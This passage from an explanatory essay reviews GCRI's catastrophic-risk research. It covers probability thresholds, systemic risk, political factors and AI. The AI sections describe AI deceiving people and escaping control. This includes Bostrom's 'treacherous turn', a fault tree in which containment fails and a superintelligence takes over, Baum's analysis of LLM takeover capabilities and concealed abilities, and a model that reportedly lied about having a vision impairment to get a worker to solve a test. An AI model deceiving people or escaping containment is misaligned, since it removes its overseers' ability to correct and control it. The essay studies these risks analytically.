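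He also rejects the idea that risk analysis is unsuited to systemic threats, which affect several parts of a system or several systems at once. Risk analysts sometimes study one component at a time, but so do some resilience specialists, and either group could take a wider view. Similarly, he argues that people using either approach sometimes neglect unlikely catastrophes, but research on global catastrophic risk shows that they don't have to.

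Baum's other examples are artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more intelligent than humans, and extraterrestrials far more powerful than humanity. Resilience might achieve little against either, since both could overwhelm any defenses people had prepared. Reducing the probability of the threat may therefore work better. Even in 2015, Baum thought some comparison of the probabilities was possible, and AI seemed the more likely threat because people were actively trying to build it.

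These examples are good evidence that risk analysis is possible without precise data, but they are less helpful for a knapsack problem. To divide a budget, a funder needs to know roughly how much more likely one threat is than another, and how much each action would reduce them. The Venetians had an easier decision because quarantine made sense across a wide range of beliefs about the plague.

### Why a probability needs a severity threshold

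Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox examined ten methods for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, they deliberately left out methods for estimating severity, though they noted that some studies concerned human extinction and others a collapse of civilization. Baum replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the probability itself depends on severity. For a particular event, such as a nuclear war, he wrote it as

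P(EC) = P₁ × P₂, where P₂ = P(S ≥ S_T)

P₁ is the probability that the event happens. P₂ is the probability that its severity, S, reaches the threshold for an existential catastrophe, S_T. Baum followed Beard and colleagues in setting that threshold at the collapse of civilization.

Suppose two analysts agree that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening, and that a war would have a 20% chance of killing at least half of humanity and a 2% chance of killing at least 90%. If one thinks civilization would collapse after losing half its people, and the other thinks it would collapse only after losing 90%, their estimates of P(EC) are 2% and 0.2%. These estimates differ tenfold even though the analysts agree on how likely a war is and how many people it might kill.

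The formula also helps explain why resilience is valuable. Preventing a war lowers P₁ for that war, while food stores can lower P₂ for several disasters. Suppose three disasters each have a 5% chance of happening and a 20% chance of causing collapse if they do. Ignoring the small chance of overlap, the total risk of collapse is 3%. Eliminating one disaster lowers the total to 2%, but halving P₂ for all three lowers it to 1.5%.

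Baum discusses two complications: catastrophes unfold at different speeds, and several may happen at once. The second matters most for GCRI's argument. A nuclear war during a severe pandemic would probably have a higher P₂ than the same war in normal times, so an analyst who uses one average figure for nuclear war would miss the interaction.

He also found that the easiest methods of estimating probabilities tend to give the poorest results. The extra work of using harder methods is not always worthwhile, since some decisions do not depend on the probability. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) welcomed the reply and accepted that there is a tradeoff between rigor and ease of use, but they argued that researchers could easily improve both. They also thought that the context of an estimate affects which claims are appropriate, and worried that terms such as "existential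 catastrophe" can be both descriptive and normative.

That worry applies to S_T. Research on soot and harvests can help predict how many people would survive a war, but deciding which outcomes count as existential catastrophes is partly a moral judgment. Baum and Barrett had already criticized thresholds based on a number of deaths. They considered a definition by Baum and Itsuki Handoh more meaningful, in which a global catastrophe exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state, but they conceded that it also leaves out the long-term effects that matter most to them.

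### How much of the assessment exists

Baum gave a talk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI*, which the event description calls GCRI's "flagship" project. Its aim was to estimate the total risk, identify the most worrying parts and find the best ways to reduce it, using both numbers and qualitative reasoning.

GCRI appears never to have completed that assessment. GCRI's *Publications* lists studies of individual risks, but neither it nor the list of work on Baum's website (2026) includes a study that combines them all. The 2017 paper offered only a concept and some initial work.

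Some of the components exist. In 2018, GCRI published a model of the probability of nuclear war that covers 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents, including the Cuban missile crisis. A companion model covers the heat, blast, radiation and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations, as well as people's perceptions of the attack. For ASI, Barrett and Baum built a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must hold for a failure to occur. To combine such models, GCRI would still have to measure severity in the same way for each risk, estimate how the risks affect one another and calculate what each suite of actions would achieve.

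### Starting from the global system

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) question whether to begin with a list of risks. They argue that such lists often confuse a hazard, such as an asteroid or a pathogen, with the risk it creates, which also depends on how society responds. They prefer to speak of a single global catastrophic risk with many contributors, and they start from the worldwide network of economic, political and social relations that most people depend on.

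In their framework, a hazard does more harm when society is vulnerable to it, and connections within the global system can amplify the damage. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the accident cost billions of dollars in lost trade. They also include latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. Termination shock is a latent risk while SAI continues.

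This approach draws attention to causes that an analyst studying one hazard at a time could miss. Arnscheidt and colleagues identify growing interconnection, declining diversity and dependence on complex technology as sources of vulnerability to many hazards. They borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade can relieve a local food shortage but also spread a large disruption around the world.

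Arnscheidt and colleagues also explain why resilience may be scarce. A company that cuts its spare capacity saves money immediately, while everyone shares the added risk of a wider failure. An integrated assessment could show that more spare capacity would be worth its cost, but someone would still have to pay or require companies to keep it.

The two approaches overlap more than their starting points suggest. Baum and Barrett cite research on global systemic risk and recommend mapping how disturbances spread, but they still want to calculate which set of actions would reduce the total risk most. Arnscheidt and colleagues doubt that anyone can know the full state of the global system, or even list all possible outcomes. They therefore favor institutions that can adapt to surprises, along with better forecasting methods.

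If they are right, no knapsack calculation can be complete. But a funder with $100 million still has to choose among actions, and the framework does not give their costs or effects. A rough calculation, tested against several assumptions about how the system might fail, would be more useful than a supposedly exact answer or a general call for adaptability.

### Militaries, war and democratic decline

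GCRI's recent work also looks for causes that many risks share, but pays more attention to political institutions. In August 2026, Baum and four specialists in military affairs and international security published *The Complex Relationship Between Militaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*. Baum describes it as a survey of the full range of effects militaries can have. Besides fighting wars, armed forces develop technology, affect the environment, operate in space and help manage catastrophes. A change in military policy could therefore reduce one risk and increase another.

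In a March 2026 article, Baum treats the Iran war as a case of disastrous high-stakes decision-making, with implications for nuclear proliferation, AI and climate change. GCRI also published a symposium on world peace that month. Baum thinks better relations between rival countries could help with a range of catastrophic risks, developing a point he and Barrett made in 2017 about large-scale violence.

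The most extensive of these projects is a series of seven articles on democracy, published between April 2025 and July 2026. Baum traces many current problems in the United States to around the 1970s, when he thinks its political culture became more individualistic, more tolerant of inequality and corruption, and less interested in civic participation. He argues that these changes weakened democracy and made it harder for the country to address catastrophic risks.

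Baum also criticizes his own profession. Experts like him usually gave politically neutral advice directly to officials, which left out ordinary citizens and did nothing to build a movement that could resist bad decisions. In 2017, he and Barrett called this the direct approach. They knew it often failed, because people may reject expert analysis or care less about the distant future, and they suggested linking catastrophic risks to issues people already cared about. Baum now puts much more emphasis on organizing citizens.

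His main historical example is the American movement of the 1980s for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union. He believes it helped end the Cold War and may even have prevented a large nuclear war. But in 2017, he and Barrett cited Mikhail Gorbachev's report from the same period that research on nuclear winter had influenced him to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. Both accounts could be true, but they don't show how much the movement and the research each contributed. An integrated assessment would need to estimate that to compare a dollar spent on organizing with a dollar spent on research.

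## What GCRI says about AI and its links to other risks

An integrated assessment would have to include artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Baum and Barrett place at the opposite end of the scale from asteroids. Astronomers can survey asteroids and calculate the energy of an impact, but nobody has built an ASI, and experts disagree about whether anyone will. GCRI broke an ASI catastrophe into conditions that analysts could study one at a time.

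### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modeled one way AI could cause a global catastrophe. In their model, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Each improvement helps it make the next, until it is far more intelligent than humans. It then gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power in a way that causes the catastrophe. An AI could do this without being hostile. For example, one whose only goal was to play chess well might take the world's resources to improve its game.

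The tree has two branches, and a catastrophe requires both. In the first branch, the ASI gains the power to take over, which happens if three conditions hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so nothing keeps the AI from gaining decisive power.

In the second branch, the ASI uses its power catastrophically. This also has three conditions:

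4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not adopt safe goals on its own.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Since all six must hold, blocking any one of them would prevent a catastrophe by this route. Review boards could stop dangerous projects before anyone created a seed AI, though they might miss secret ones. Safety research could help people give the AI better goals. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with an AI that improved slowly, but enhanced humans could also build an unsafe ASI.

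Barrett and Baum divide three of these conditions further, but they are less certain about the logic of the fourth, safe goals. Before a seed AI starts improving itself, its designers might give it safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to correction or take some other precaution. Barrett and Baum don't know whether any one of these measures is enough or all four are necessary, so they mark this part of the tree "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is about 6% if one measure is enough, because all four would have to fail, and about 94% if all four are necessary, because any single failure would be enough.

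To calculate the chance of a catastrophe, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the six conditions, but each must be conditional on the ones before it:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

Suppose containment fails in half of all cases and people fail to provide safe goals in half of all cases. If the failures are independent, both occur in 25% of cases. But a careless developer might do both jobs badly. If goals are unsafe in 80% of the cases where containment fails, both failures occur in 40% of cases, even though each still occurs in half of all cases.

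### What the numbers can tell

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assign illustrative numbers to the tree based on the views of Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel expects such an AI to reveal its bad values while it is still weak, because a consistent set of lies is hard to maintain. He is also more optimistic than Bostrom that people can teach an AI human values and that a superintelligent AI might develop acceptable values by itself.

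| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 10% |
| People fail to give safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 30% |
| AI does not adopt safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 90% |

Baum and his coauthors chose all these figures themselves, and set the other three probabilities to 1 for convenience. Bostrom's column then gives a 51% chance of catastrophe and Goertzel's gives 10%. Averaging each row with the weights shown and multiplying the averages gives 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 25%.

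The second row affects the total most. Accepting Bostrom's view on that row alone raises the total to 42%, while accepting Goertzel's lowers it to 18%. Reversing the weights on containment would raise it only to 29%.

Averaging row by row also assumes that whether Bostrom or Goertzel is right about one condition is independent of who is right about the others. With equal weights, this method gives 26%. If there is instead a 50% chance that Bostrom is right about everything and a 50% chance that Goertzel is, the answer is about 31%.

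Baum and colleagues had low confidence in their estimates and thought 25% was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. They doubted that anyone was certain to create a seed AI, and both experts could be wrong.

They found the tree more useful for thinking about confinement, or restricting an AI's contact with the outside world. Strong confinement makes escape less likely, but it could also give the AI fewer chances to learn human values. Suppose it cuts the chance of containment failure from 50% to 30% but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 70%. The product of the two rises from 20% to 21%, so the precaution does slight harm, even though an analyst who looked only at containment would have recommended it.

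GCRI claims the model is useful even when its inputs are uncertain. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, say the most useful result of such modeling is often better understanding and communication rather than the final number. The tree can also show which uncertainties most need research and which early developments to monitor.

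*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a wider body of work on catastrophic AI risk as difficult to use directly for setting priorities or comparing policies. The confinement example has the same limitation. The tree shows the tradeoff, but choosing between policies also requires estimates of both effects.

### Whether to launch a superintelligence

The fault tree covers the danger from ASI but not the dangers that a safe ASI might remove. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) considered an AI that could solve problems such as nuclear weapons and global warming if it worked as intended. He asked whether people should launch it if it had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it. Launching would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50%, but Baum thought the right choice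 would still depend on the details.

Baum and Barrett later used ASI as an important example of a risk-risk tradeoff, because whoever decides whether to launch one also has to consider the danger of not launching it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that other catastrophic risks total 10% without ASI, that launching an ASI now carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that a safe ASI would reduce the other risks to 2%. The total risk from launching is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%, which is lower than the 10% risk without ASI.

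Now suppose developers wait while they make the ASI safer. Other risks have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe during the wait, but the risk from the ASI falls from 5% to 2%. A safe ASI again leaves a 2% risk afterward. Civilization has to survive all three risks, so the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 5.9%.

Waiting is therefore better than launching now, but only because the delay makes the ASI safer. If the ASI risk stayed at 5%, waiting would raise the total risk to 8.8%. Waiting lowers the total only if it brings the ASI risk below about 3.1%. Developers who trust the other numbers should wait if they expect a delay to do that, and launch if they don't.

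There is little reason to trust estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence about this risk, so experts often fall back on their best guesses. In the example, changing the risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI) by one or two percentage points reverses the decision, and nobody can estimate that risk so precisely.

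The example also assumes that a safe ASI would greatly reduce other risks. If it reduced them only from 10% to 6%, launching now would bring the total risk to 10.7%, which is worse than never launching. An ASI might design vaccines or find dangerous asteroids, but it could end the risk of nuclear war only if governments accepted its solutions or were unable to refuse them.

Whether losing control to an ASI is itself a catastrophe is a moral question. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that it is not, though they don't endorse this view. Someone who thinks it is would have to count even a "successful" takeover as a loss. Keeping the ASI contained would avoid that problem, but the outcome would then depend on the people who controlled it, who might use it to cause a catastrophe.

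Competition makes waiting less attractive. Suppose a rival might launch an ASI during the delay, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it did, the total risk would be about 11.8%. Waiting would be worse than launching now if the chance of a rival launch exceeded roughly 17%. Every developer could reason this way about the others, and all of them might launch too early.

Baum's most useful suggestion is to make people less tempted to risk launching an ASI. He argued that they would be more willing to do so if they were already facing war, poverty or severe warming. If other risks in the example totaled 5% instead of 10%, never launching would be safer than launching now or waiting. Work on nuclear weapons or climate change could therefore reduce AI risk too, provided the people deciding whether to launch cared about the total risk. Food stores and refuges would probably help less against the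 ASI itself, since Baum had argued in 2015 that resilience might achieve little against it.

### From superintelligence to language models

Large language models such as GPT-4 gave Baum real systems to examine. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) asked what an AI would need in order to take over, and no longer treated superintelligence as the milestone that mattered. He also gave more attention to a gradual takeover, in which people hand more and more of the economy to many connected AI systems until they can't manage without them.

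He expressed the risk as

R = P_T × P_K

P_T, the probability that an AI is able to take over, depends on six capabilities. P_K, the probability that a takeover catastrophe follows if the AI has that ability, depends on the AI's goals.

| Characteristic | What Baum found in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Increasing its own intelligence | Possible in narrow areas, but people and large investments drove progress |
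| Strategizing | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Substantial promise, including some skill at deception |
| Hacking | Useful to human hackers, but not an autonomous attacker |
| Technology research | Useful to human scientists, but not an independent researcher |
| Economic productivity | Substantial promise, but uncertain business models |
| Dangerous goals | Unresolved |

Baum thought there was a low, perhaps very low, probability that existing models could take over. He did not rule it out, because models might have undiscovered abilities, researchers might be wrong about what a takeover requires, or models might be hiding what they could do. He also thought deep learning, the method behind these models, seemed to have fundamental limits, but he warned against relying on any one expert's opinion, including his own.

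His evidence now describes an earlier generation of AI. One study he cited had asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, and the model failed, answering "We need both to survive." *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, describes leading systems that can write and debug software, use other tools and help plan multi-step scientific or operational tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

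These gains undermine the 2024 assessment of strategizing, which Baum considered arguably the most important capability for a takeover. They do not by themselves show that a model could take over, because Baum's test was whether an AI could pursue its own long-term goals against intelligent opposition, which is harder than completing a long task for a user.

Baum also wrote that he would be much more concerned if language models were doing most of the leading research on language models. FAS now recommends watching for the automation of AI research as a sign that the technology's course is changing. In 2024, Baum advised governments to monitor such developments and prepare stronger measures in case warning signs appeared. Given that advice, the progress since then is a reason to repeat his assessment before relying on its conclusion that stronger measures might be unwarranted.

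By 2024, Baum had moved away from one of his earlier views. In 2017, he and his coauthors gave 90% weight to Goertzel's idea that an AI would reveal its bad values before it learned to deceive people, noting that the AI of the time was nowhere near able to outwit humans with elaborate lies. In his later work, Baum called reports of unexpected deception especially concerning, and cited a model that had reportedly claimed to be a person with a vision impairment so that a worker would solve an online test for it. But people noticed these deceptions while the models were still too weak to take over, which partly supports Goertzel. The evidence counts against Goertzel's claim that deception would be too difficult for such systems, but it doesn't show that people would catch a more capable one.

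### AI's effect on nuclear, biological and other risks

AI can affect other catastrophic risks without becoming superintelligent. Baum (2026) lists a 2021 paper with Victor Galaz and 13 others, *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, among his work on AI and the environment. AI used for routine tasks can create systemic risks. For example, if many farms relied on the same system to decide what to plant, one error could damage harvests in many places at once, even if none of the six conditions in the ASI fault tree held.

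Baum's 2024 paper mentions other links, including research on using language models to create dangerous pathogens and to provide information for making chemical weapons. He separates these from takeover because people would be using the AI as a tool. That distinction makes sense in a study of takeover, but an integrated assessment would need to include both kinds of risk.

GCRI has explained why AI should be studied together with nuclear and biological risks, but it appears not to have calculated how much AI changes them or published a numerical model that links AI to either. Its models of ASI catastrophe and nuclear war are separate, and no title on Baum's list, which runs to January 2026, suggests a combined model. His *Parsing AI Risk in Early 2025* is a commentary article, and the 2026 paper on militaries is a survey.

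*Converging Risks* is closer to that subject. It draws on workshops that FAS held with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded the report, on AI's connections with biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. More than 300 people took part. FAS uses a standard formula from national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI could increase all three factors. It could help an attacker do more, add complexity that hides weaknesses, and leave people less time to respond. If each factor rose by 20%, the risk would rise by about 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728. Separate studies of the three effects would each find an increase of only 20%. But AI can also help defenders. If it raised the threat by 20% and reduced vulnerability by 20%, the risk would fall by 4%.

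GCRI's fault tree begins with an AI that gains power over humanity, while FAS gives much more attention to people and institutions using AI badly. FAS still takes loss of control seriously, and notes that the line between threat and vulnerability could blur. Weak oversight is a vulnerability, but a powerful AI that escapes that oversight becomes a threat itself.

Baum and Barrett also differ from FAS on how to choose policies. They would calculate the best use of a budget, while FAS looks for measures that would help across several possible futures, such as better testing, stronger cyber defenses and public health plans. Baum and Barrett do discuss one such measure, Wilson's proposal for a single treaty on all catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. It would set common rules for laboratory safety, scientific publication and precaution. A government could support the treaty without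 knowing whether AI or biotechnology was the greater danger, but it would still need to judge whether the treaty would hold back research that could make either technology safer.
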